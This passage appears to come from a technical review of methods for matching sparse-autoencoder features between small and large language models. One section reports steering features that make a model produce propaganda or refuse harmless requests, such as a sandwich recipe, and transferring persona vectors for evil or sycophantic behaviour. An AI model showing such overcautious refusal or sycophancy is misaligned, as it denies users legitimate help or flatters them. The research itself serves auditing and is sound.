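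$$\beta_i^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_i(x)\, d_i^{\mathrm{chat}} - x^m \rVert^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta_i^{\mathrm{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 confirms that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. To tell the two errors apart, the researchers repeat the calculation separately on the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and on the part it missed.

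The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them had one of the two errors. They then trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text and does not penalise the decoder norms. Its exclusive latents showed very little of either error. BatchTopK is still biased towards shared features, because a shared latent reduces reconstruction error for two models instead of one.

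In every pair of real models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, the crosscoder found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. Their simulation did not reproduce this symmetry, and they suspect it comes from some peculiarity of their models or training setup. If the same thing happened with a small and a large model, coverage and the shared fraction would be nearly equal, and the comparison would miss the asymmetry it was meant to measure.

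### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tackle the bias by reserving some latents for each model before training starts. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts: $I_A$ for model A only, $I_B$ for model B only, and $I_S$ for both. It minimises

$$\Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2$$

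plus an auxiliary term, with BatchTopK limiting how many latents are active. A latent in $I_A$ cannot write to model B at all, and B's reconstruction error has no influence on its training. It therefore has no incentive to become a shared latent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design against a known answer by building a toy model with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction. Of these, 2.5% belonged only to model A and another 2.5% only to model B, for a total of 102. A few concepts were active on each example. Some were active more often than others, and some tended to occur together. Model A's activations were the sum of its active concepts. Model B's were also the sum of its active concepts, but with a random affine transformation applied to imitate the unrelated coordinates of a different network.

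The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the variant with designated shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case with real models. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

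The DFC's drawback was generally a higher rate of false positives. Some of its supposedly exclusive latents corresponded to shared concepts, and others to no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety auditing, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one, but it is a problem for estimating overlap, because every shared concept placed in an exclusive partition lowers the estimate. The toy model is also an easier test than real models in one respect, since each of its concepts is either wholly shared or wholly exclusive, with no splitting or partial overlap.

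The researchers then compared two pairs of real models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with Deepseek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The two models in each pair split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched activations at points where both models had read the same text. Each comparison used 100 million activation pairs, half from web text and half from chat data. The dictionary for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 latents.

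No list of true concepts exists for a real model, so the researchers devised an *exclusivity score* that does not depend on the crosscoder's own dictionary. They first learn a linear map directly from one model's activations to the other's, a form of stitching. They use this map to transfer a latent's direction to the other model, then *steer* both models by adding the corresponding direction to each model's activations as it generates text. Claude 4.1 Opus rates how similar the resulting changes in behaviour are, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not carry over.

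For each method, the researchers sampled 500 exclusive latents per model and kept only those that were interpretable and had a clear effect when steered. The DFC's latents were concentrated at a score of 5. Many of the standard crosscoder's scored only 1. For that method, "exclusive" meant the 500 latents with the most extreme relative norms, but these averaged 0.89 on the Llama side and 0.17 on the Qwen side, so even the most lopsided latents still wrote to both models. Scores for shared latents were almost the same under the two methods. One weakness of the score is that a latent can also get a 5 just because the linear map translates it badly.

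Qwen's exclusive partition contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and accusations of Chinese "debt-trap" diplomacy. Llama's contained one for American exceptionalism. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Party-alignment feature made Qwen write propaganda, and suppressing it made the answer more truthful. Steering each of the two main political features across 30 prompts had a strong effect in the feature's own model and almost none in the other.

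In the second pair, the DFC found another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model and two features in GPT-OSS-20B. One makes GPT-OSS-20B say it is ChatGPT. The other controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up text instead of reciting the protected work. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but they had not known about this refusal mechanism.

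They also tested whether the shared part of the dictionary aligned the two models. They took three *persona vectors* from Llama, directions that make it evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. None was close to any single latent (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the dictionary did not already contain them. To translate a vector, they found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and took a weighted average of those latents' Qwen directions. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as the original made Llama sycophantic. This is good evidence that the shared latents correspond to similar things in the two models, at least for broad traits like these.

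This method does not estimate overlap, because the researchers choose the proportion of latents in the exclusive partitions in advance. They tried 1%, 3% and 5%. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most latents in these partitions captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, so the size of a partition does not show how many real differences it contains.

"Exclusive" here also means only that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still have the concept of alignment with the Communist Party. A probe might be able to read that concept from Llama's activations, in which case the feature would be readable in both models but would not have the same effect in both.

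### Dictionaries trained for agreement

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Because the models are about the same size, the experiment works as a control that indicates how much of a dictionary different models can share when there is no large gap between them.

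Each of the four models has its own encoder and decoder, but they share a dictionary. In half of the training steps, all four models jointly determine which latents are active for a piece of text, and in the other half one randomly chosen model determines this for all four. Each decoder must reconstruct its own model's activations both from that model's latent activations and from those of each other model.

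A separate SAE for each model explained an average of 83.1% of the variance in that model's activations. The common dictionary explained 80.3%, even when latents were selected separately for each model. A standard crosscoder explained only 57.4%. The common dictionary's latents also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as latents matched between separate SAEs.

These figures are weaker evidence of overlap than they seem, because the training rewards agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that it directly optimises two of their three criteria for sharing, namely whether the models select the same latents and whether the activations correlate. A feature that exists in only one of the four models faces the same disadvantage as in a crosscoder, because giving it a latent helps only one reconstruction. A latent can also help reconstruct the activations of a model that lacks the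 feature, if that feature tends to occur alongside others the model has.

Explained variance also depends mostly on features that are active often or strongly, so it resembles the weighted overlap more than the shared fraction. One of the models could lack thousands of rare features without much effect on the 96.6%.

The researchers' best evidence against circularity comes from freezing the dictionary and adding a model that was not used to train it. They left out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, and then fitted only an encoder and a decoder for the left-out model. On average, these explained 97.9% as much variance as the left-out model's own SAE. This shows that the dictionary is not merely a compromise among the models it was trained on. But the left-out model's encoder still learns to reproduce the other models' choice of latents, and the test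 does not check for features that only the left-out model has.

Agreement is lower on measures further from the training objective. For the same piece of text, about 59 of each model's 128 most active latents were common to all four models. Descriptions written for a latent in one model mostly fit that latent in the others, but scores for how the latents related to the models' inputs and outputs correlated across models at only 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share the latents' meanings more fully than their functions.

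Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, use a different method to build a single dictionary. They first map the activations of several models into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, using a small linear adapter for each model and two networks shared by all. Then they train one ordinary SAE, with 32,768 latents, in that space. For the same text, any two models' sets of 32 active latents had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, so they shared roughly 24 of the 32. Random sets would overlap by about 0.001. Pairs that included OLMo-2-7B, which they connected only after training the common space, overlapped just as much.

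Here too, the training itself produces much of the agreement. One part of the objective pulls different models' representations of the same text together before they reach the SAE. Kim and colleagues also screened the models and kept only those whose activations a linear map could already align well with Llama's. The retained models all scored at least 90% on the screening test, and the rejected ones scored at most 5%. Because of this screening, the result describes only compatible models.

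The common space can also omit a large model's distinctive features. OLMo-2-7B was the largest of the five models, and its activations have 4,096 dimensions. Mapping them into the 3,072-dimensional common space and back preserved only 73% of their variance, compared with 97–98% for each of the other models in the same test. The SAE cannot detect features in the lost variance, so those features cannot reduce OLMo's measured overlap with smaller models.

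### How well do two SAEs on the same model agree?

The simplest check on any of these methods is to compare a model with itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The two SAEs shared only 30% of their latents when each had 131,000 latents and was trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% when each had about 33,000 and was trained on Pythia-160M.

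Both SAEs describe the same activation space, so Paulo and Belrose could compare the latents' directions without using activations on text. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A many-to-one rule gave nearly the same fraction of shared latents, so the one-to-one rule does not explain the low figure.

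Some unmatched latents are interpretable. One latent on Pythia-160M responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When the researchers trained nine on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in any of the other eight.

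These results set a *seed ceiling* on comparisons between models. If two SAEs trained on one model with different seeds share 30% of their latents, two different models with exactly the same features should appear to share about 30%, given the same kind of SAE and the same matching rule. A measured overlap of 20% would then be two-thirds of the achievable overlap, and would not show that the models differ in 80% of their features.

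Dividing the measured overlap by the ceiling, as in that example, is only a rough correction because it assumes that SAEs find shared features no more reliably than other features. But the most frequently active latents tend to recur across seeds, and the features that a small and a large model share are probably among the more frequent ones. If so, the correction overestimates the shared fraction.

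The ceiling also depends on how the SAEs are set up. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the dictionary gets wider and as more latents are active per token, and rises with longer training. Older SAE designs, which use an activity penalty like the one in the basic SAE loss, agreed more across seeds than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Larger models tended to have lower ceilings, although the Llama SAE also had four times as many latents as the Pythia one. If a researcher compares a small model with a series of larger ones and uses a wider SAE each time, the measured overlap could fall as the models get larger even if they all had the same features.

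*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) shows how sharply measured overlap can depend on SAE settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels and called a latent stable if it had a close match in both of the other SAEs. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 latents active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256 active, a comparison of Pythia-70M with itself would find almost no overlap.

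Lim and colleagues also found that statistics from a single SAE are good predictors of which of its latents will recur. A simple classifier using six statistics from one training run separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor, with an AUROC of 0.816, was *neighbour crowding*, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected isolated latents to be more stable, but crowded latents recurred more often. A possible explanation is that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every training run learns many latents.

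The classifier carries over to larger models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.831 for a classifier trained on that model's own latents. Researchers could therefore discard the latents most likely to depend on the random seed before comparing two models, without training several SAEs on each. The remaining matches would be more trustworthy, but this would also discard real features that SAEs find only some of the time, such as the one for country names in court citations.

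Joint dictionaries avoid the need to match features between two separately initialized dictionaries, but their results still vary between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken retrained their DFC on Llama and Qwen with two more random seeds. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, while the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese political features each appeared in two.

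### The effect of dictionary width

Changing the number of latents in an SAE changes which features it finds, even in the same model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in a wider SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a narrower one, and called the latent *novel* if the cosine similarity was below 0.7.

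When two SAEs of different widths were trained on the same model, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the wider one (43%) were novel, meaning they had no close match among the 768 in the narrower one. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the narrower SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding novel latents to the narrower SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed. Comparing SAEs in this way can therefore give a feature overlap of only 57% even when both come from the same model.

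Most of the other latents in the wider SAE represented the same information as the narrower SAE's latents. Some were more specific versions of a single latent in the narrower SAE, and others combined several. The sparsity penalty might explain the combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at once. With nine latents, the SAE can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one needs to be active. The penalty favours the nine-latent solution, although the model has only six features.

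Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in practice by training a small SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. The small SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. They conclude that no dictionary width gives a complete list of basic features, and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task.

Any choice of SAE width affects the measured shared fraction. Lan and colleagues, like many others, gave both models in a pair the same number of latents: 32,768 each for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and 16,384 each for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. To see how equal widths can affect the result, suppose a small model has 20,000 features and a large one has the same 20,000 plus 80,000 rarer ones, so the true shared fraction is 20%. Suppose also that each SAE finds its model's most used features first, with no seed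 errors.

| Latents in each dictionary | Features found in small model | Features found in large model | Measured shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The measured fraction reaches the true value only when the dictionary is wide enough for everything in the large model.

By that point, the small model's SAE has 80,000 spare latents, which it may use to split or combine features it has already found, while the large model's SAE is still using its latents for new features. The small model's single feature for days of the week could then become seven latents, none similar enough to the large model's version to count as a match, and the measured fraction would drop below 20%. Giving only the large model a wider dictionary avoids some of this splitting, but wider dictionaries also tend to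 match less closely across seeds, so the ceiling on measured overlap falls as the large model grows.

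## How many features match when small and large models are compared directly?

Only a few studies have matched the features of a small language model against those of a larger one, and most of them use models that differ in size by a factor of two to four. In the studies that give a count, typically about a fifth of latents have a match that passes the researchers' filters. This share does not visibly fall as the size ratio grows, but the studies would probably not detect a fall. They mostly use dictionaries of about the same size for both models, and their methods can find as little as 22% overlap between a model and its own fine-tuned version.

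### How many pairs survive filtering

Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, which is 2.3 times as large, and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, which is roughly four times as large. Every layer has its own SAE, so they compared many combinations of layers. After filtering the feature pairs and removing those that shared a feature with another pair, they kept 10–30%, typically about 20%.

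Filtering removed most of the pairs in the Pythia comparison. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, the filter for punctuation and similar tokens left 8,170 of 32,768 pairs. The one-to-one rule reduced these to 4,796, or 15% of the original pairs. Across all 55 combinations of layers, an average of 13% of pairs remained, with a range of 6% to 23%.

The one-to-one rule can remove most of the pairs that pass the token filter. Between layer 1 of both models, it cuts 23,600 pairs to 7,553, because many latents in the small model have the same partner in the large one. Some of the discarded latents probably have no real counterpart and were paired with the best match available. Others may represent finer-grained versions of their partner's feature, if the small model's SAE used spare latents to split features.

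A pair can also pass the filters without being a real match, because it needs only a correlation just over 0.1 and one shared keyword. The true overlap could therefore be higher or lower than 20%.

Because the dictionaries are equally wide, 4,796 one-to-one matches make up 15% of each, so coverage and the shared fraction cannot differ here.

Whether 20% is low depends on what the method finds for models with nearly the same features. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B with its fine-tuned version at three layers of each, and on average 22% of pairs survived. This average understates what the two models share because it includes comparisons between different layers, but even for the best combination of layers only 34% survived. For Gemma-1-2B and its fine-tuned version, compared at a single layer, about 50% survived. For Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, successive generations of the same size,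 the average was 18%. The result for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B is therefore close to both averages for models of the same size.

Lan and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, which were of lower quality. When they compared two of these from the same model, Pythia-70M, one twice as wide as the other, they kept only about 3.5% of pairs, a smaller share than between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

### What a high SVCCA score measures

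Lan and colleagues also measured how well the surviving pairs correspond as a group, using *singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA). Put the decoder directions of the $n$ surviving latents from one model into the rows of a matrix $X$, and their partners' directions into the same rows of a matrix $Y$. The first step is to decompose each matrix:

$$X = U_X S_X V_X^{\top}, \qquad Y = U_Y S_Y V_Y^{\top}$$

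The columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are the main ways in which the latents differ from one another, in order of importance. SVCCA keeps the top $k$ columns of each and treats the rest as noise. It then looks for a weighted combination of columns from each side such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}\left(U_{X,k}\,a,\; U_{Y,k}\,b\right)$$

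Further combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, give $\rho_2$, $\rho_3$ and so on. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations. It does not depend on how each model's coordinates are rotated, so it can compare Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, with Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584.

For example, one axis in the small model might separate latents for times from latents for places. If an axis in the large model separates the paired latents in the same way, the correlation along these axes is high. If we shuffle the pairs so that the small model's "Monday" latent is matched with the large model's "France" latent, the correlation disappears.

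For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. This is strong evidence that the surviving pairs correspond.

The score gives very little information about the pairs that did not survive, because they contribute no rows to $X$ or $Y$. Suppose that 3,277 of 16,384 pairs (20%) survive. The score would be 0.70 whether the other 13,107 latents in the large model were all features that the small model lacks, or the small model had every one of those features and the matching had failed to pair them.

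Discarding matched feature pairs can raise the similarity score. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories. The SVCCA score was 0.73 for all matched pairs and rose to 0.94 when they dropped pairs that activated most strongly on full stops or padding. For one combination of Pythia layers, dropping pairs that shared a feature with another pair raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. A study that kept only its best few hundred pairs could report a high score for two models that share almost no other features.

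SVCCA is also a lenient measure, because it lets each set of directions stretch as well as rotate. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) is stricter. It correlates the distances between all pairs of latents in one model with the distances between their partners in the other. For the same Gemma layers, the RSA score was only 0.195. This is far above the random baseline of about 0.0004, but it means latents that are close together in one model are only somewhat more likely to be close together in the other.

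*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two Gemma models with much the same procedure. SVCCA scores peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, and were 0.64–0.71 for neighbouring middle layers. Early layers scored about 0.35, and the last Gemma-2-9B layer tested averaged 0.37. Random pairings never scored above 0.034. The peak fell to 0.69 when several latents were allowed to share a partner.

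The scores do not show what share of the larger model's features have a counterpart in the smaller one, so they do not support Son and colleagues' conclusion that people could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and deploy them unchanged on the 9B model. A tool built on the smaller model would not cover features of the larger model that have no counterpart.

Whether models share the most features in their middle layers depends on the measure. Son and colleagues separately measured how strongly the activations of paired latents correlate, which is a more direct test of whether the same inputs activate them. This correlation was highest in early and late layers, such as layer 2 of both models, and layer 22 of the smaller with layer 39 of the larger. Yet SVCCA scores for layer 39 dropped to 0.37. Lan and colleagues also found some sets of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6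 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. A layer can therefore have many good individual matches and still have a low SVCCA score.

### Same-size models at two scales

In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues matched latents more thoroughly, although their models were about the same size. For each latent in Pythia-160M, they searched every layer of Mamba-130M for the latent with the most correlated activations, using a million tokens of text and 24,576 latents per layer. The best correlation averaged 0.68. More than 55% of the Pythia latents had a match above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95.

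Much of the difference between this 55% and the 20% that Lan and colleagues report probably comes from the rules for matching. Wang and colleagues searched all layers at once, let several latents share the same partner, and did not filter out punctuation. Latents for punctuation and other single tokens tend to match very well, so removing them lowers the count.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters. To see how much disagreement comes from other sources, they also compared two separately trained Pythia models and two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. The table gives the average best correlation.

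| Comparison | Models of about 150 million parameters | Models of 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Two Pythia models | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Two SAEs on one Pythia model | 0.806 | 0.878 |

At least part of the increase in the first row must come from SAEs agreeing better on larger models, rather than from larger models having more in common. The last row also rises, and there both SAEs describe the same model, so the underlying features are identical. At both sizes, the Pythia–Mamba figure is 94% of the figure for two Pythia models, so there is no sign that the two architectures become more alike. Paulo and Belrose, using a different type of SAE and a stricter definition of a match, found that SAEs tend to agree less on larger models, so it is unclear whether the seed ceiling rises or falls with size.

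The search direction also affected the result. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's latents gave an average of 0.74, while the reverse search gave 0.68. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which match easily. They also compared Pythia with a third architecture, RWKV, and the averages were 0.61 in one direction and 0.49 in the other. All of these models have between 130 and 169 million parameters, so a difference between the two directions is not enough to show that one model has more features.

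### Rhyming words in Llama and Gemma

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives a small real example of how much coverage and the shared fraction can differ. To study how Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B choose rhymes, Jacopin needed a list of latents for rhyming words. The latents came from *cross-layer transcoders*, which are related to SAEs, and their latents can write to several later layers of the model.

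Jacopin compared each latent's output direction with the model's vector for every token and kept the latents whose closest token was an ordinary English word. Jacopin then used a pronouncing dictionary to sort these words by their endings, and counted any ending shared by at least two words as a rhyme group. Llama had 12 groups, Gemma had 35, and 8 endings appeared in both.

Coverage is therefore 8 out of 12 (67%), while the shared fraction is 8 out of 35 (23%). Even if Gemma had had all of Llama's groups, the shared fraction would have been at most 34%.

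Jacopin suggests that a model with fewer parameters develops fewer features specific to single words. The numbers fit that explanation, but the two models also come from different companies and have different training data, tokenizers and numbers of layers.

The dictionaries also differ. Llama's had 524,288 latents in total and Gemma's had 425,984, so Gemma's lead does not come from having more latents to search. But when Jacopin used a dictionary of about 2.5 million latents on the same Gemma model, the number of rhyming words rose from 98 to 209. The shared fraction would probably have been lower with that dictionary, even though neither language model had changed.

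The groups are also a rough guide to what each model represents. Two of the groups found only in Llama are "is" with "his" and "were" with "her". Gemma must represent such common words somehow, so they are probably missing from its list because of the dictionary or the selection rules. A group that appears in both lists may also contain different words in each. For one ending, Llama has "will" and "il", while Gemma has "will", "still" and "until".

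### A gap of more than fifty to one

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) has the widest size gap of any of these comparisons. It compares diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in all positions over many steps instead of writing one token after another. The small model, MDLM, has 124 million parameters. The large ones, Dream and LLaDA, have 7 billion and 8 billion, about 56 and 64 times as many. The dictionaries are similar in size, with 12,288 latents for MDLM and 14,336 for Dream.

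Zhou and colleagues compared latents related to three attributes of text (sentiment, topic and formality) rather than whole dictionaries. For each attribute, they picked the 50 latents in each model whose activity best separated two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative film reviews. They then calculated how much each latent's direction raises or lowers the scores of about 42,000 tokens that appear in both models' vocabularies. They used the cosine similarity between two latents' lists of score changes to measure how similar their effects are. For each latent, they found the best match among the other model's 50, then averaged the similarities of these best matches over both models.

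| Large model | Attribute | From small model to large | From large model to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream (7B) | Sentiment | 0.170 | 0.229 |
| Dream (7B) | Topic | 0.166 | 0.259 |
| Dream (7B) | Formality | 0.191 | 0.373 |
| LLaDA (8B) | Sentiment | 0.133 | 0.146 |
| LLaDA (8B) | Topic | 0.135 | 0.149 |
| LLaDA (8B) | Formality | 0.142 | 0.178 |

In every row, the large model's latents have better matches in the small model than the small model's latents have in the large one. If the large model had many extra features, we would expect the opposite, since those features would have no good match in the small model. But the selection excludes most such features. The comparison uses exactly 50 latents from each model, all related to the same attribute, so it leaves out a feature for, say, subtle legal distinctions.

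Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream's latents are more specific, so each corresponds cleanly to one latent in MDLM, while MDLM's broader latents partly match several in Dream. Many Dream latents may also match the same few in MDLM, which the search allows.

The similarities look low, with the best pair reaching 0.54 with Dream and 0.47 with LLaDA, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated latents would score. The researchers point out that the average over all 2,500 pairs is close to zero. That baseline is too easy to beat, because the best of 50 candidates will score above the average even if all 50 are random.

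Their same-size comparison does not help, because the method would give a low score even if the two models had identical features. They matched MDLM with SEDD, another 124-million-parameter diffusion model with the same architecture and training data but a different training objective. The best matches had an average similarity of only about 0.08, and they conclude that the training objective determines which features a model learns. However, for this pair they compared the latents' directions directly, without going through the vocabulary, and two separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. The best of 50 random directions in a 768-dimensional space also has an average similarity of about 0.08.

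There is no valid same-size score to compare with the scores for Dream and LLaDA, so we can't tell how much of the dissimilarity comes from the size gap rather than from differences in architecture and training or from the SAEs.

### Is there a trend with size?

The table lists the comparisons in order of size ratio. Where a range appears, it covers different layers or attributes.

| Models | Size ratio | Latents per dictionary | What counts as a match | Result |
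|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | About 1 | 24,576 each | Highest correlation in any layer | Average 0.68 or 0.74, depending on direction |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | About 1 | 16,384 each | One-to-one, after filtering | 8–28% of pairs kept |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 65,536 and 32,768 | One-to-one, after filtering | 7% kept, SVCCA 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B | About 2 | 524,288 and 425,984 | Same rhyme ending | 67% of the smaller model's groups, 23% of the larger's |
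| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 2.3 | 32,768 each | One-to-one, after filtering | 6–23% kept |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | About 4 | 16,384 each | One-to-one, after filtering | About 10–30% kept, SVCCA up to 0.70 |
| MDLM and Dream | 56 | 12,288 and 14,336 | Most similar effect among 50 latents | 0.17–0.19 from small to large, 0.23–0.37 from large to small |
| MDLM and LLaDA | 64 | 12,288 for MDLM | Most similar effect among 50 latents | 0.13–0.14 from small to large, 0.15–0.18 from large to small |

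In the last column, 0.68 is a correlation between activations and 0.13 is a similarity between effects on the vocabulary, so the difference between them does not measure a fall in overlap.

The share of feature pairs that Lan and colleagues kept is the only measure available at several size ratios, and it shows no trend across them. It averages 18% for the two 2B Gemma models and 13% for the two Pythia models, and is typically about 20% for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The lowest figure, 7%, is for one late layer of two Llama models of the same size. The share varies more between layers of a single model pair than it does between most of the model pairs.

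*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports a 24% match in meaning between features of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and those of Gemma, which is at least 16 times larger. This is close to the 20% typical of Lan and colleagues' comparisons, but the similarity may be a coincidence because they measured how features' activations correlate, not whether their meanings match.

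The lack of a trend is only weak evidence against a falling shared fraction. The nested-set prediction, with the number of features proportional to parameter count, implies a true shared fraction of about 44% for the two Pythia models and 25% for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Both pairs could still produce the same measured overlap if the dictionaries are the same size. For MDLM and Dream, the prediction implies a true fraction of less than 2%, but comparing 50 chosen latents from each model cannot measure it.

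No published study appears to have compared one small model with a series of larger ones from the same family, which is the comparison we would most like to see. Wang and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Lindsey and colleagues came close by training a crosscoder on three models of increasing size, but they did not count the features that each model had. Zeng and colleagues counted features in four models but did not match them across models. Lim and colleagues also worked with several model sizes, but they studied whether latents recur within one model rather than across sizes.

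*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides most of what a direct comparison needs: SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The SAEs also learn how long each latent tends to stay active across tokens. Latents were generally more persistent in larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between model size and median persistence. Larger models may have extra features for tracking information over long stretches of text, or they may equally track the same features for longer. Matching the latents of the six larger models against those of Pythia-160M would help distinguish these explanations, but because all the SAEs have the same number of latents, it could still understate how many features the small model lacks.

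## Which features carry over between model sizes, and which do not?

One way to test which kinds of features a small and a large model share is to carry features from one model into the other and check whether they still work. Counting matched latents does not show this. In the main study of this kind, features for the structure of text carried over fairly consistently from smaller models to larger ones, while features for meaning carried over either well or hardly at all. However, the method favours common features, and a feature can fail to carry over even when both models have it.

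### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a smaller model A with a larger model B from the same family and ran both on the same web text. They then stitched the models together by learning two affine maps between their activations (each a matrix multiplication plus a constant), one going up from A to B and one going down from B to A:

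$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations for the same token, each taken from one chosen layer. Training minimises

$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B \rVert^2$$

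averaged over tokens and dimensions. The first two terms penalise errors in predicting the other model's activations. The last two penalise whatever a round trip loses, and the researchers gave them equal weight ($\alpha = 1$). They picked a layer in A and joined it to the layer in B with the highest SVCCA score.

To test the upward map, the researchers ran the smaller model as far as the chosen layer, mapped its activations into the larger model, and let the larger model's remaining layers make the prediction. They tested the downward map the same way, with the models swapped. The table gives the loss in each case, with the percentage increase over the normal loss of the model that makes the prediction.

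| Models | Normal loss | Small to large | Large to small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 and 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 and 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 and 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

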